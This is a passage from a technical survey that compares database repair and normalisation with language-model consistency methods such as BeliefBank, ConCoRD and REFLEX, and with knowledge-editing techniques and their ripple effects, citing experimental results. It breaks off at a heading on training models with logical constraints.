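The two salaries come from slides for *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, a proposal by Jasmin Mousavi and Arash Termehchy of Oregon State University to apply database repair to language models. The table doesn't show which row is right. Similarly, if a language model answers "Warsaw" to one question about Marie Curie's birthplace and "Paris" to another, the user can't tell which is right from the answers alone.

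### Answers that hold in every repair

Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, proposed a way to get reliable answers without deciding which row to keep. A repair is a smallest change that makes the data satisfy the constraints, and the word also covers the database that results. An answer is consistent, or certain, if it holds in every repair:

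certain answers to q = ⋂ { q(r) : r is a repair of the database }

The payroll table has two repairs, one with each salary. A query for the exact salary returns 80,000 in one and 65,000 in the other, so it has no certain answer. A query for employees who earn above 60,000 returns employee 783626 in both, so that answer is certain. Deleting both rows would also satisfy the rule, but it is not a repair, because the company could put either row back without violating the rule.

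A certain answer can still be false, for example if the employee really earns 50,000 and both files are wrong.

### What counts as a smallest change

The definition of a minimal repair depends on how one measures change. *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* (Wijsen, 2019) gives an example, adapted here to offices. Each person may have only one room and each room only one person, but the table lists Anna in room 1, Ben in room 1 and Ben in room 2. Deleting the middle row removes both conflicts. Deleting the other two rows does too, and this repair is minimal in the sense that neither row can be restored without creating a conflict. If a repair must delete as few rows as possible, only the single deletion qualifies. If the company trusts the source of the middle row more than the sources of the others, it should keep that row and delete the other two.

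Some repairs add or alter rows. If somebody has deleted Warsaw from the Place table, the software can either remove Marie Curie's row or restore row 10, although it would have to invent the name and country. The two salaries may belong to different employees, one of whom has a mistyped id. In that case, the right repair is to correct the key and keep both rows.

Rules that trigger further deletions add to the possible repairs. *On Multiple Semantics for Declarative Database Repairs* (Gilad, Deutch and Roy, 2020) describes a database of American researchers that wrongly includes a European grant. Four rules set out what should follow when the grant is deleted, such as removing its winners and then their papers. Depending on how the software interprets the rules, the smallest repair deletes seven, six, four or two further rows. The two-row repair removes only the links between the grant and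 its winners, so the researchers and their papers stay. Finding the smallest repair under that interpretation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Real systems differ too. When several triggers apply at once, PostgreSQL runs them in alphabetical order and MySQL in the order they were created.

### The cost of checking every repair

Twenty employees with two salaries each give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, repairs. Often the software can avoid building any of them by rewriting the query. Each repair keeps exactly one row for each id, so an employee certainly earns above 60,000 if the table has a row for that id and every such row is above 60,000:

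∃ s Salary(i, s) ∧ ∀ s [ Salary(i, s) → s > 60,000 ]

An ordinary database can run this on the inconsistent table, reading two rows for employee 783626.

Not every query has such a rewriting. Koutris and Wijsen (2018), in *Consistent Query Answering for Primary Keys in Logspace*, completed a classification of yes-or-no queries that combine tables without using any table twice, where each table has one primary key. Some of these queries can be rewritten as a single SQL query. Others need a more powerful query language but can still be answered quickly. The rest are coNP-complete. A single repair in which the answer fails is enough to refute that answer, but no known method always finds such a repair quickly.

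A small change in the tables can make an easy query hard. Suppose one table records the city where each person lives, another records one honorary citizen for each city, and both contain conflicting entries. The query "Does anyone live in a city that has made them its honorary citizen?" can be answered quickly. If the first table instead records a city for each person in each year, the same question becomes coNP-complete. Wijsen reports that nearly all queries that only follow foreign keys to primary keys, by far the most common kind, are easy.

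In these results, the query is fixed and only the data grows. *Getting to the Root* (Hannula, 2026) lets the query grow as well. Suppose a query links a person to a birthplace, the birthplace to its country, and so on through k tables. Evaluating the rewritten query directly can take about nᵏ steps for n rows, but Hannula shows that one pass is enough. The software starts near the end of the chain and discards a place if any of its conflicting rows names a country that has no row, because some repair would keep that row. It then discards people whose rows include a missing or discarded place. If anybody is left, the answer is yes in every repair. Hannula proves that a fast method also exists for a wider class of queries, provided that keys have one column and a limited number of the query's variables determine all the others. Without that limit on the variables, the problem is probably harder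 than coNP.

A softer approach counts how many repairs support an answer. *Combined Approximations for Uniform Operational Consistent Query Answering* (2025) builds repairs one deletion at a time and allows both conflicting rows to be deleted. In its example, a table gives the same id to Alice and to Tom. The repair that keeps neither row has probability 0.25, and the two that keep one row have probability 0.375 each. With those figures, the answer "above 60,000" would be 75% probable instead of certain, because one of the repairs contains no salary. Computing the exact share of repairs is very hard, but random sampling can estimate it well and efficiently when the query is fixed and the constraints are primary keys.

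### Carrying repair over to language models

Mousavi and Termehchy proposed four ways to apply these ideas to a language model. In one, which they call fact-based repair, a program takes a rule, such as "a person born in a city was born in the country that contains it", and samples facts that follow it. It then queries the model about each fact. If the model answers that Curie was born in Warsaw but that her country of birth was France, the program edits the model's weights so that its answers satisfy the rule. A larger sample makes the model more likely to satisfy the rule in general, but each edit takes time, so they suggest looking for the smallest set of edits that is sufficient.

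Constraint-based repair would be quicker than correcting each fact separately. Models generalise from their training text, so a model may represent the constraint itself, incompletely or wrongly, somewhere in its weights. Correcting that representation could fix all the facts the constraint covers at once. Mousavi and Termehchy offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it.

The remaining proposals leave the model's weights unchanged. A program can find the people and places in the question, look up the rules that apply, translate those rules into English and add them to the prompt as steps to follow. It can also check the answer and, if the answer breaks a rule, replace or drop words until it passes, then ask the model for a fluent version.

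Mousavi and Termehchy see problems with all four. Weights hold facts only implicitly, so an edit may not change the intended one. A model, like a database, also has many possible repairs. Twenty independent conflicts with two solutions each would give more than a million repaired models, each a full set of weights. They suggest keeping a few that differ least from the original, which again requires deciding how to measure the difference. Text is also hard to repair because replacing a word may fix one sentence but leave another, with a different structure, still violating a constraint.

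Mousavi and Termehchy's experiments cover only a small part of their proposal. They asked Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, to write sentences containing three to five given words, such as "dog", "run" and "field". They put the requirement in the prompt, enforced it as the model generated text, or did both. ROUGE-L measures overlap with human-written sentences, and a perfect score is 100.

| Method | All words present | ROUGE-L | Seconds per sentence |
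|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with two examples | 38.7% | 31.3 | 1.8 |
| Soft enforcement alone | 0% | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Strict enforcement alone | 100% | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Prompt without examples, soft enforcement | 83.4% | 36.5 | 5.3 |
| Prompt without examples, strict enforcement | 100% | 25.9 | 25.3 |

Only strict enforcement guaranteed that the required words appeared, but it lowered quality and took more time. The soft method lowers the probability of sentences that miss a required word, and it worked only when the prompt had already steered the model towards suitable sentences. None of this tests factual consistency, since "The dog ran across the field on the Moon" would satisfy the constraint.

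### BeliefBank

Two years earlier, Kassner and colleagues had built BeliefBank, a working system that repaired a model's answers outside the model. It stores each answer as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence. One entry is ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9). Rules also have weights, so "if X is a dog, X has a tail" might carry a penalty of 0.8 for each dog without a tail.

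The system then solves a weighted MaxSAT problem, which means finding the assignment of true and false that breaks the least total weight of rules and beliefs. Each rule becomes a statement with "or". "If a poodle is a dog, it has a tail" turns into "a poodle is not a dog, or it has a tail", which is false only for a dog without a tail. Suppose a model accepts "a swallow is a bird" with weight 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" with weight 0.6, and a rule of weight 1.0 says that nothing is both. There are four possible assignments:

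| Bird | Fish | What it breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | the rule | 1.0 |
| true | false | the belief about fish | 0.6 |
| false | true | the belief about birds | 0.9 |
| false | false | both beliefs | 1.5 |

The solver picks the assignment that costs 0.6, so the store now records that a swallow is not a fish. (BeliefBank in fact writes an exclusion as two rules, one in each direction, which doubles the cost of keeping both beliefs but does not change the result here.)

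The outcome depends on the weights. If the model had given "fish" a weight of 0.95, the solver would have dropped "bird" instead, leaving the store consistent but wrong. Other beliefs can prevent this. Suppose the model's beliefs also include "swallows do not have gills", with weight 0.7, and there is a rule, with weight 0.8, that fish have gills. Keeping "fish" would then mean giving up "bird" (0.9) and either the gill belief or the rule (at least 0.7), for a total of at least 1.6. Dropping "fish" gives up only 0.95, so the solver drops it.

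Unlike database repair, which satisfies every constraint, weighted MaxSAT violates a rule whenever doing so minimizes the total weight of violations. If the exclusion rule had a weight of 0.5, the swallow would have stayed both a bird and a fish. The solver also returns a single assignment, whereas consistent query answering considers all the repairs. If "Warsaw" and "Paris" had equal weights, the solver would return one of them without telling the user that they were tied.

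BeliefBank has a second mechanism, which Kassner and colleagues call feedback. Before each new question, the system adds to the prompt the three stored beliefs about the same thing that would clash most with one of the possible answers. The model they tested answered that swallows have gills, but answered that they do not when the prompt first stated that swallows are not fish.

### What BeliefBank achieved

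Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 85 animals and plants, with 12,525 true-or-false facts and 2,612 rules. The model was the T5-large version of Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021 with under a billion parameters. The questions arrived in ten batches, and these are the scores after the last one:

| Setup | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| Feedback, random beliefs on the topic | 77.8 | 72.3% |
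| Feedback, most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| Solver and most relevant feedback | 86.6 | about 95% |

Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the stored beliefs obey, or 1 − τ. The solver minimises the weight of broken rules, so a high consistency score is expected. The rise in F1 is more interesting, because consistent answers can still be false. Macaw answered yes to too many statements. It accepted about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and the false ones included the claim that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules against a thing being both A and B are well suited to removing these wrong yes answers. A current model would rarely accept such statements, so the same rules would have less to correct.

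The answer key also favoured the solver. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and used the rules to work out the labels of the rest. Many of the "correct" answers therefore came from the same rules the solver used to repair the model's answers, so part of the gain in F1 is agreement with the rules.

In a brief further trial, a person corrected the wrong beliefs, six on average, in the store after the first batch. By the end, F1 and consistency were each two points higher, excluding the effect of the corrected beliefs themselves.

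### How a rat became a cat

Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed the answer. BeliefBank contains rules such as "cats have tails" and weaker reverse rules such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or …". Kassner and colleagues added the reverse rules because otherwise a store with every belief marked false would avoid most violations. Macaw also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and each of these answers slightly supported "a rat is a cat".

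Suppose, for example, that eight backward rules, each with weight 0.3, remain broken unless the solver labels the rat a cat. Leaving them broken carries a penalty of 2.4. Labeling the rat a cat carries a penalty of 0.9 for overriding the model's own belief and 1.0 for breaking a strong rule that rats are not felines. That total of 1.9 is lower, so the solver labels the rat a cat.

The solver adds up penalties as though each were independent evidence. Tails and whiskers tend to occur together, so eight shared features are much weaker evidence than eight independent ones. Record matching makes the same mistake with members of one family. Giving the rule about felines an infinite weight would have prevented the error about the rat, but it would also make the rule impossible to override where it is wrong. Many of BeliefBank's exclusions are based on the approximation that neighbouring entries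 in a dictionary's noun hierarchy never overlap.

### ConCoRD

People had to collect BeliefBank's rules in advance. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with an entailment classifier. Its system, ConCoRD, takes several candidate answers to each question, turns them into statements, and uses the classifier to predict which pairs imply or contradict each other. A MaxSAT solver then picks one answer per question. In the paper's example, a model's top answer for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan is "Tbilisi". The classifier labels the two statements contradictory, and the solver switches Afghanistan to the model's next choice, Kabul.

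ConCoRD derives its weights from probabilities. If the model gives an answer probability p, the penalty for rejecting that answer is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the classifier gives a relation probability p, the penalty for breaking it is −ln(1 − p). Rejecting an answer with probability 0.9 adds a penalty of 2.2, and rejecting one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6, so near-certain answers carry much more weight than in BeliefBank, which sums confidences directly. One setting controls the balance between the model and the classifier, and another discards relations that the classifier predicts with low confidence.

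Mitchell and colleagues tested two sizes of Macaw on BeliefBank's facts but asked the questions differently, so their baselines are higher than the 69.3 above.

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with BeliefBank's rules | F1 with estimated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.914 |
| Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.905 | 0.931 |

The estimated rules worked better than the ones people had collected. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that filtering relations by confidence works better than applying fixed rules rigidly. They also adjusted the penalties so that a few false implications could not easily overturn a belief, which helped on every dataset.

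The gains were much smaller on real search questions, where the system compared candidate answers with a sentence from a relevant document. F1 for a 3-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.332 to 0.351, while always choosing the best of the four candidates would have scored 0.423. The best classifier also varied by task, for no obvious reason. Because the classifier compares statements in pairs, ConCoRD cannot use a rule that needs two premises, such as "Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw is in Poland".

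### REFLEX

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, had the language model write the rules itself. For a multiple-choice question, their system, REFLEX, turns each option into a statement and asks the model for a set of reasons that would together imply it. It then asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the statement. The process repeats for the reasons, down to a fixed depth. REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. This produces over 350 statements per question on average, and a MaxSAT solver finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty.

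On a question about the effect of heating ice, the model judged the correct option, "heating ice will leave a puddle", to be false. But it accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two facts imply the correct option. The solver changed the model's judgment of that option to true, making it consistent with the other three.

Kassner and colleagues used Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model, on three sets of questions, mostly about science:

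| Dataset | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1% | 79.4 → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9% | 74.0 → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6% | 80.2 → 80.0% |

Answers became more consistent without becoming more accurate. Fifty wrong answers that were examined help explain why. In about 30% of them, the model had not produced a rule needed for the right answer. When asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, it chose a lung over the liver because it never mentioned that people have two lungs. In about another 30%, false beliefs were too strong for the solver to overturn. About 10% involved bad rules. In one, the model reasoned that some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, so some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

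BeliefBank's rules came from outside the model and carried information that the model had failed to apply. REFLEX's rules came from the same model as its beliefs, so the rules and beliefs can be consistent with each other while sharing the same mistakes. This may be why accuracy rose with BeliefBank but not with REFLEX, though the two systems also used different models and questions. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with larger models such as ChatGPT, but had not tested this.

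### Solvers since 2025

Newer work uses solvers to find conflicts as they arise and to allow for uncertain rules. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) translates each new answer from a model into logic and adds it to all the model's earlier answers about the same problem. If all the statements can be true together, the system accepts the new answer. Otherwise, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that cannot all be true. Suppose a model has generated four statements: Curie was born in Warsaw, Warsaw is in Poland, Curie won two Nobel Prizes, and Curie was not born in Poland. The core contains every statement except the one about the prizes. This narrows the search for the error but does not show which of the three remaining statements to drop.

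*Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method for choosing between two candidates for an argument's unstated premise. Because it is uncertain which statements imply or contradict each other, the method samples many possible sets of these links, solves a weighted MaxSAT problem for each set, and averages the results. In one worked case, it sampled 100 sets for each candidate, out of 450 possible sets for one and 400 for the other. Averaging makes the choice less dependent on any single doubtful link, and it resembles counting the share of repairs that support an answer.

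### Who supplies the rules and weights

| System | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The designer | None, since every rule is absolute |
| BeliefBank | Two public collections of facts and word meanings, filtered in part by hand | The model's confidence, and two values for rules, tuned on 1,072 labelled facts |
| ConCoRD | An entailment classifier | Probabilities from the model and the classifier, with two tuned settings |
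| REFLEX | The language model | The model's confidence, with nine tuned settings |

Replacing people with models saves work but gives up the main strength of a database rule, which is that somebody who knows the subject has decided it is true. *LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary* (2026) describes a keynote in which the database researcher Angela Bonifati reported that existing methods for writing graph data rules with language models produce many that are redundant or meaningless in practice. She also reported that when language models were tested on repairing inconsistent graphs directly, their repairs often had a valid format but were very rarely correct. Models have improved since those tests, but she gave a reason for involving people that applies to any model, which is that the data often allows several repairs and nothing in it shows which one is right.

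People can guide repairs without writing every rule. Wijsen notes that almost all definitions of the smallest change ignore what the data means, and suggests declaring which repairs are acceptable, much as constraints declare which databases are. *A Logic-Based Framework for Database Repairs* (Fröhlich, Meier and colleagues, 2025) lets a designer list queries whose answers a repair must preserve. For the Curie tables, the list might include a query for who won each Nobel Prize, so that no repair could resolve a conflict over Curie's birthplace by deleting her.

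Weights are harder to set by hand, because few people could say whether "birds have wings" deserves 0.8 or 0.9. All three belief systems therefore tune their weights on questions with known answers, and the tuned values may not suit other subjects. Using a model's confidence as a weight has a more basic weakness, which is that the solver treats a confident error as strong evidence and may change true beliefs to fit it.

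BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX all leave the model's weights unchanged, so their corrections exist only in the surrounding system. Kassner and colleagues suggested passing such corrections back to the model by training it further or editing its weights.

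## Changing one fact: updates in a database and edits to model weights

Editing a model's weights looks like changing a cell in a database table, but changing one cell is enough only because someone has designed the tables so that nothing else needs to change.

### Why one cell is enough

Suppose the designer had left out the Place table and put everything about birthplaces into Person:

| id | name | birthplace | country of birth |
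|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie | Warsaw | Russian Empire |
| 2 | Pierre Curie | Paris | France |
| 4 | Bronisława Dłuska | Warsaw | Russian Empire |

This table records twice that Warsaw is in the Russian Empire, once for Marie and once for her sister. If the designer switches to present-day countries, they have to change both rows, and changing only Marie's would leave Warsaw in two countries. Designers call this an update anomaly. Deleting Pierre's row would also delete the only record that Paris is in France.

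Normalisation is the method of dividing up tables so that each fact has one place. The designer looks for functional dependencies, which here form a chain:

id → birthplace → country

Country depends on birthplace, but birthplace is not a key of Person, so birthplace and country belong in a separate table with one row per place. Separating them restores the original Person and Place tables, with an extra row in Person for Bronisława. These tables are in third normal form, which roughly requires every non-key column to depend on a key, the whole key, and nothing else.

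No table now stores anybody's country of birth. The software works it out when somebody asks:

country of birth(Marie Curie) = country(birthplace(Marie Curie))

If a clerk wrongly changes her birthplace id from 10 to 11, the next query for her country of birth returns France instead of Poland, even if nothing else in the database changes.

Designers do sometimes keep copies, usually for speed. Suppose another table holds the number of people born in each country, so that a web page doesn't have to count them on every visit. Changing Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris should lower Poland's total from 2 to 1 and raise France's from 1 to 2. A trigger on the birthplace id column can make both changes by subtracting one from the old country's total and adding one to the new country's whenever a value changes. The designer has to know that the totals depend on birthplaces and write the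 trigger to update them.

The update now consists of three changes, and a power cut after the first would leave the totals wrong. A transaction prevents this by making the update atomic, meaning that either all three changes take effect or none do. In a typical design, the software writes each change to a log before altering the stored tables, and adds a final entry when the transaction commits. After a crash, it completes the transactions that have this entry and undoes the rest. It also undoes all three changes if the trigger fails or a constraint rejects any of them.

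### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Knowledge editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), and the edit replaces the object.

The most widely used approach, locate-then-edit, first finds where the model recalls the fact. Park and Jo (2026) describe the usual test in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Researchers add random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, which usually stops it from giving the right answer. They then restore the original values one location at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. The main site is in the feed-forward parts of the early to middle layers, which process each token separately, at the last token of the subject's name. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) caution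 in *The Anatomy of an Edit* that this test is a poor guide to where an edit works best, so researchers often try several layers.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, set out the arithmetic of the edit itself. A feed-forward layer multiplies a list of numbers k by a matrix of weights W to give another list, v:

Wk = v

Editing researchers call k the key and v the value. The key encodes the subject, and the value encodes the relation and the object. To move Curie's birth to Paris, a program searches for a new value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then adds a matrix Δ to the weights so that

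(W + Δ)k = v\*

The simplest matrix that does this is

Δ = (v\* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Unlike a database key, k does not belong to one subject alone. Any other key k′ that overlaps with it gives a changed value as well:

(W + Δ)k′ = Wk′ + (v\* − v) × (kᵀk′ / kᵀk)

If the last fraction were 0.3 for Pierre Curie's key, his value would shift by 30% of the change meant for Marie's. The early method ROME makes a refined version of this change in one layer, and MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts Δ to directions that should leave the values for a large sample of existing keys unchanged.

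Edits to a model's weights still interfere with one another, unlike updates to separate records in a database. Park, Kim and Jo made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. At the end, the model edited with MEMIT gave none of the new answers. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave 96.5% of them but kept only 16.5% of the tested facts about other subjects. Their method, SUIT, bases the edit on the parts of the key that are most specific to the subject. With SUIT, the model gave 99.6% of the new answers and kept 71.9% of the other facts.

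A database update replaces the value that queries read, but an edit to a model's weights may not remove the old fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, give the example of an edit that changes Marie Curie's discovery from radium to krypton. They took thousands of edits made with ROME and MEMIT and, for each method and model, trained one mask, a pattern of weights to switch off in an edited layer. They then tested the masks on edits not used in training. In 68% to 82% of these cases, the model again preferred the original answer to the new one. The masks switched off at most 15.3% of the layer's weights and could hardly have contained the answers to facts outside their training data, so most of the old facts had evidently survived. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit adds a signal strong enough to suppress the old fact in later layers.

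### Separate entries for wordings and directions

A model can also learn a fact for one wording without learning it for others. Park and Jo trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 500 altered facts. It then gave the new answer to 99% of the prompts used in training but to only 28% of paraphrases. With a version of MEMIT adapted to LLaDA, the figures were 91% and 56%.

The direction in which a fact is stated can matter even more. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on a fact in one direction often failed to retrieve it in the other, and named this the reversal curse. In an example repeated in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), a model learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but cannot identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026)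 argues that the curse is too loosely defined when it is summarised, as it often is, as "A is B" failing to teach "B is A", because a fair test needs a relation and its proper inverse, such as "was born in" and "is the birthplace of".

Ordinary training still produces the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both directions, so that they could learn that the relation was reversible. Other facts appeared in only one direction, and models trained with ordinary next-token prediction answered close to 0% of questions in the missing direction correctly. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the failure mathematically for a simplified model. In that model, training on forward statements fills one block of a weight matrix but leaves the block needed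 for reverse answers at zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues had more success with masking, which hides part of a statement and trains the model to restore it. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, then correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 16.7% of those about nonsense words. BERT-large, an older model designed for masking, reached 86.4% and 60.2%. But if the training never hid the name that answered the reversed question, accuracy dropped to 0%. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse had very different representations, and a simple statistical test found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models had learned the fact and its reverse as two separate entries, though they did not rule out a more complicated link.

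Well-known facts are probably less affected, because training text gives them in both directions. Biographies say that Curie was born in Warsaw, and guides to Warsaw list her among the people born there. This helps a model learn the fact in both directions but makes the fact harder to edit. An edit that changes Curie's birthplace to Paris acts when the model processes her name. The question "Which scientists were born in Paris?" doesn't contain her name, so the altered weights receive a different key.

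### Measuring what follows from an edit

When a model holds related facts separately, changing one leaves others out of date. The changes that should follow are the edit's ripple effects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test for them. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

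| Measure | Question after the edit | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Now includes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, as Prince founded it |
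| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Asking for Curie's country of birth after changing her birthplace is a case of compositionality I. If the Person table also had a spouse id, "Where was Pierre Curie's wife born?" would be a case of compositionality II, and changing the same cell would also change its answer.

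Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. The methods that changed weights still averaged between 38% and 66% on the models of the time. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored highest.

Recent scores are no better. Park, Kim and Jo made 100 separate edits about popular subjects. They do not name the model for this test, but their main experiments used models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues made 120 edits from the same part of the benchmark to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They did not report logical generalisation.

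| Method | Edits | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 21.0% | 48.2% | 0% | 100% |
| SUIT | 100 | 25.7% | 49.7% | 0% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 18.8% | 25.6% | 0% | 13.1% |
| ROME | 120 | – | 20% | 4% | 73% |
| MEMIT | 120 | – | 18% | 3% | 79% |

AlphaEdit also scored 100% on preservation, but only 59.7% on relation specificity, so edits often spoiled other facts about the same subject.

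The alias scores vary a lot, probably in part because researchers treat failed edits differently. Park and Jo ran MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, scored only the 44 of 100 edits that took effect, and got 100% on aliases. Logical generalisation was still only 19% on those edits, so failed edits do not explain the low score. On Qwen2.5 7B, where 99 of the 100 edits took effect, logical generalisation was 6%.

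Edits fail most consistently on Compositionality II. The phrase "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain Prince's name, and the model may identify him only after the layers that hold the edit. A result from Cao and colleagues fits this explanation. They left the weights unchanged and adjusted the model's internal values in the middle and late layers while it answered, which raised the score on Llama 2 7B to 25%. But only 82% of the edits themselves worked, compared with 99% for ROME.

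Putting a new fact in the prompt still has more effect than editing it into the weights. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, compared methods on the same 100 RippleEdits edits. The unedited Qwen2.5 7B scored 15.2% overall. It scored 43.8% with the new fact in its prompt, 16.8% after AlphaEdit and 14.5% after ROME.

### Triggers for model weights

If an edit does not spread by itself, software can work out what else should change and edit that too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with logical rules. It first searches Wikidata for chains of relations that often lead to the same answer as a single relation. For example, a person's father's spouse is often the person's mother. It then uses a language model to discard rules that don't generally hold, which leaves about 180 of 3,120 candidates. Suppose somebody wants to edit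 a model so that Alice's father is Carol. The program finds the rule about mothers, queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and edits Alice's father and mother in one batch.

For Llama 3 8B, the scores without and with ChainEdit were:

| Editing method | Logical generalisation | Success of the original edit |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 → 58.7% | 99.8 → 90.0% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 → 61.5% | 98.8 → 98.2% |
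| LoRA | 23.7 → 65.7% | 100.0 → 99.9% |

MEMIT lost some of the original edits because a batch often contains several facts about one subject. Edits for these facts start from nearly the same key but need different values. MEMIT-Merge is a version of MEMIT that handles this conflict.

ChainEdit's rules were mined for the relations that RippleEdits tests, so the gain would probably be smaller on other subjects. The rules are also less reliable than those in a database trigger, which a designer writes for a known dependency. One example from Dong and colleagues derives a person's nationality from their country of birth, which would miss Marie Curie's French citizenship. Other rules are ambiguous. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Alice should get Carol's father or Carol should get Alice's, but the edit doesn't show which. Relying on the model's own answers adds another risk,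 since a mistake about Carol's spouse would put a second false fact into the weights. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits may grow exponentially as the set of rules expands.

Each additional edit can disturb facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. On average, 62.5% of the related facts changed as they should, but the edits also spoiled 64.7% of the facts meant to stay the same. The damage was greater for facts whose keys were closer to the edited key, which is consistent with the overlap formula.

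The JNO method lists the related facts to change and the facts to keep before it changes the weights. It chooses all the new values together and penalises large changes to keys that overlap with the facts to keep. It then tests whether the planned values produce the intended answers. If the main fact fails this test, or more than one related fact does, JNO abandons the whole edit, much as a database undoes a transaction when a constraint fails.

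On Llama 3 8B, 96.3% of edits passed this check. Logical generalisation reached 72.1%, compared with 63.1% for the best rival, and relation specificity reached 72.4%, compared with 58.7%. Without the check, more edits went through but logical generalisation fell to 66.4%. The edits accumulated in one model, so a bad edit may have damaged earlier ones. AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalisation in this test, compared with the 21.0% that Park, Kim and Jo measured. One important difference between the two tests, among several, is that Huang and colleagues also gave every method the related facts to edit.

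### Which guarantee is missing

Atomicity is the easiest database guarantee to provide for model edits. A developer can edit a copy of the model, test it, and deploy it only if every test passes, so users get either the old weights or the new ones. But the tests can cover only the facts that someone has thought to list.

A list of dependent facts helps much more, as ChainEdit's results show, but nobody can write a complete one for a large model. Editors also need to know which unrelated facts share weights with the edited one, because the edit can disturb them, a problem that doesn't arise with rows in a table. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) presents a way to predict these disturbances from the model's internal representations and maps the connections among 11,427 facts. Its predictions correlated with the observed effects 62.2% better, on average, than those of an earlier method. A developer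 can use such a map to decide which facts to protect or retest, but the map does not update them.

The more basic gap is that a model has no single stored copy of a fact that every related answer depends on. A normalised database needs no list of the answers that depend on Curie's country of birth, because it looks the country up each time. In one version of their test, Dong and colleagues used only questions whose intermediate facts the model already knew. Without ChainEdit, logical generalisation was still only 19.5%, even though 99% of the edits had worked. The model had the new fact and the facts needed to draw the conclusion, but usually failed to combine them.

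A single copy would therefore help only if the model used it for every related question. Step-by-step reasoning might achieve this if the model first recalled Curie's new birthplace and then named the country that contains it. Singh tried something similar on questions that link two or three facts, with the edits stored in a table outside the model. Answering in one go gave 22.5% accuracy. Splitting each question into steps at first gave only 5.0%, because the program stopped whenever a step involved an unedited fact. Once the program let the model answer those steps from its weights, accuracy rose to 47.5%.

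## Training a model to satisfy logical constraints

Knowledge editing changes one fact at a time, so somebody has to work out which other facts should change with it. A developer can instead train a model on a general rule that covers many facts, such as "nothing is both a bird and a fish". Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are wrong. To train on a rule, the developer adds to the loss a second term that is high when the outputs break the rule.

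### Turning a rule into a penalty

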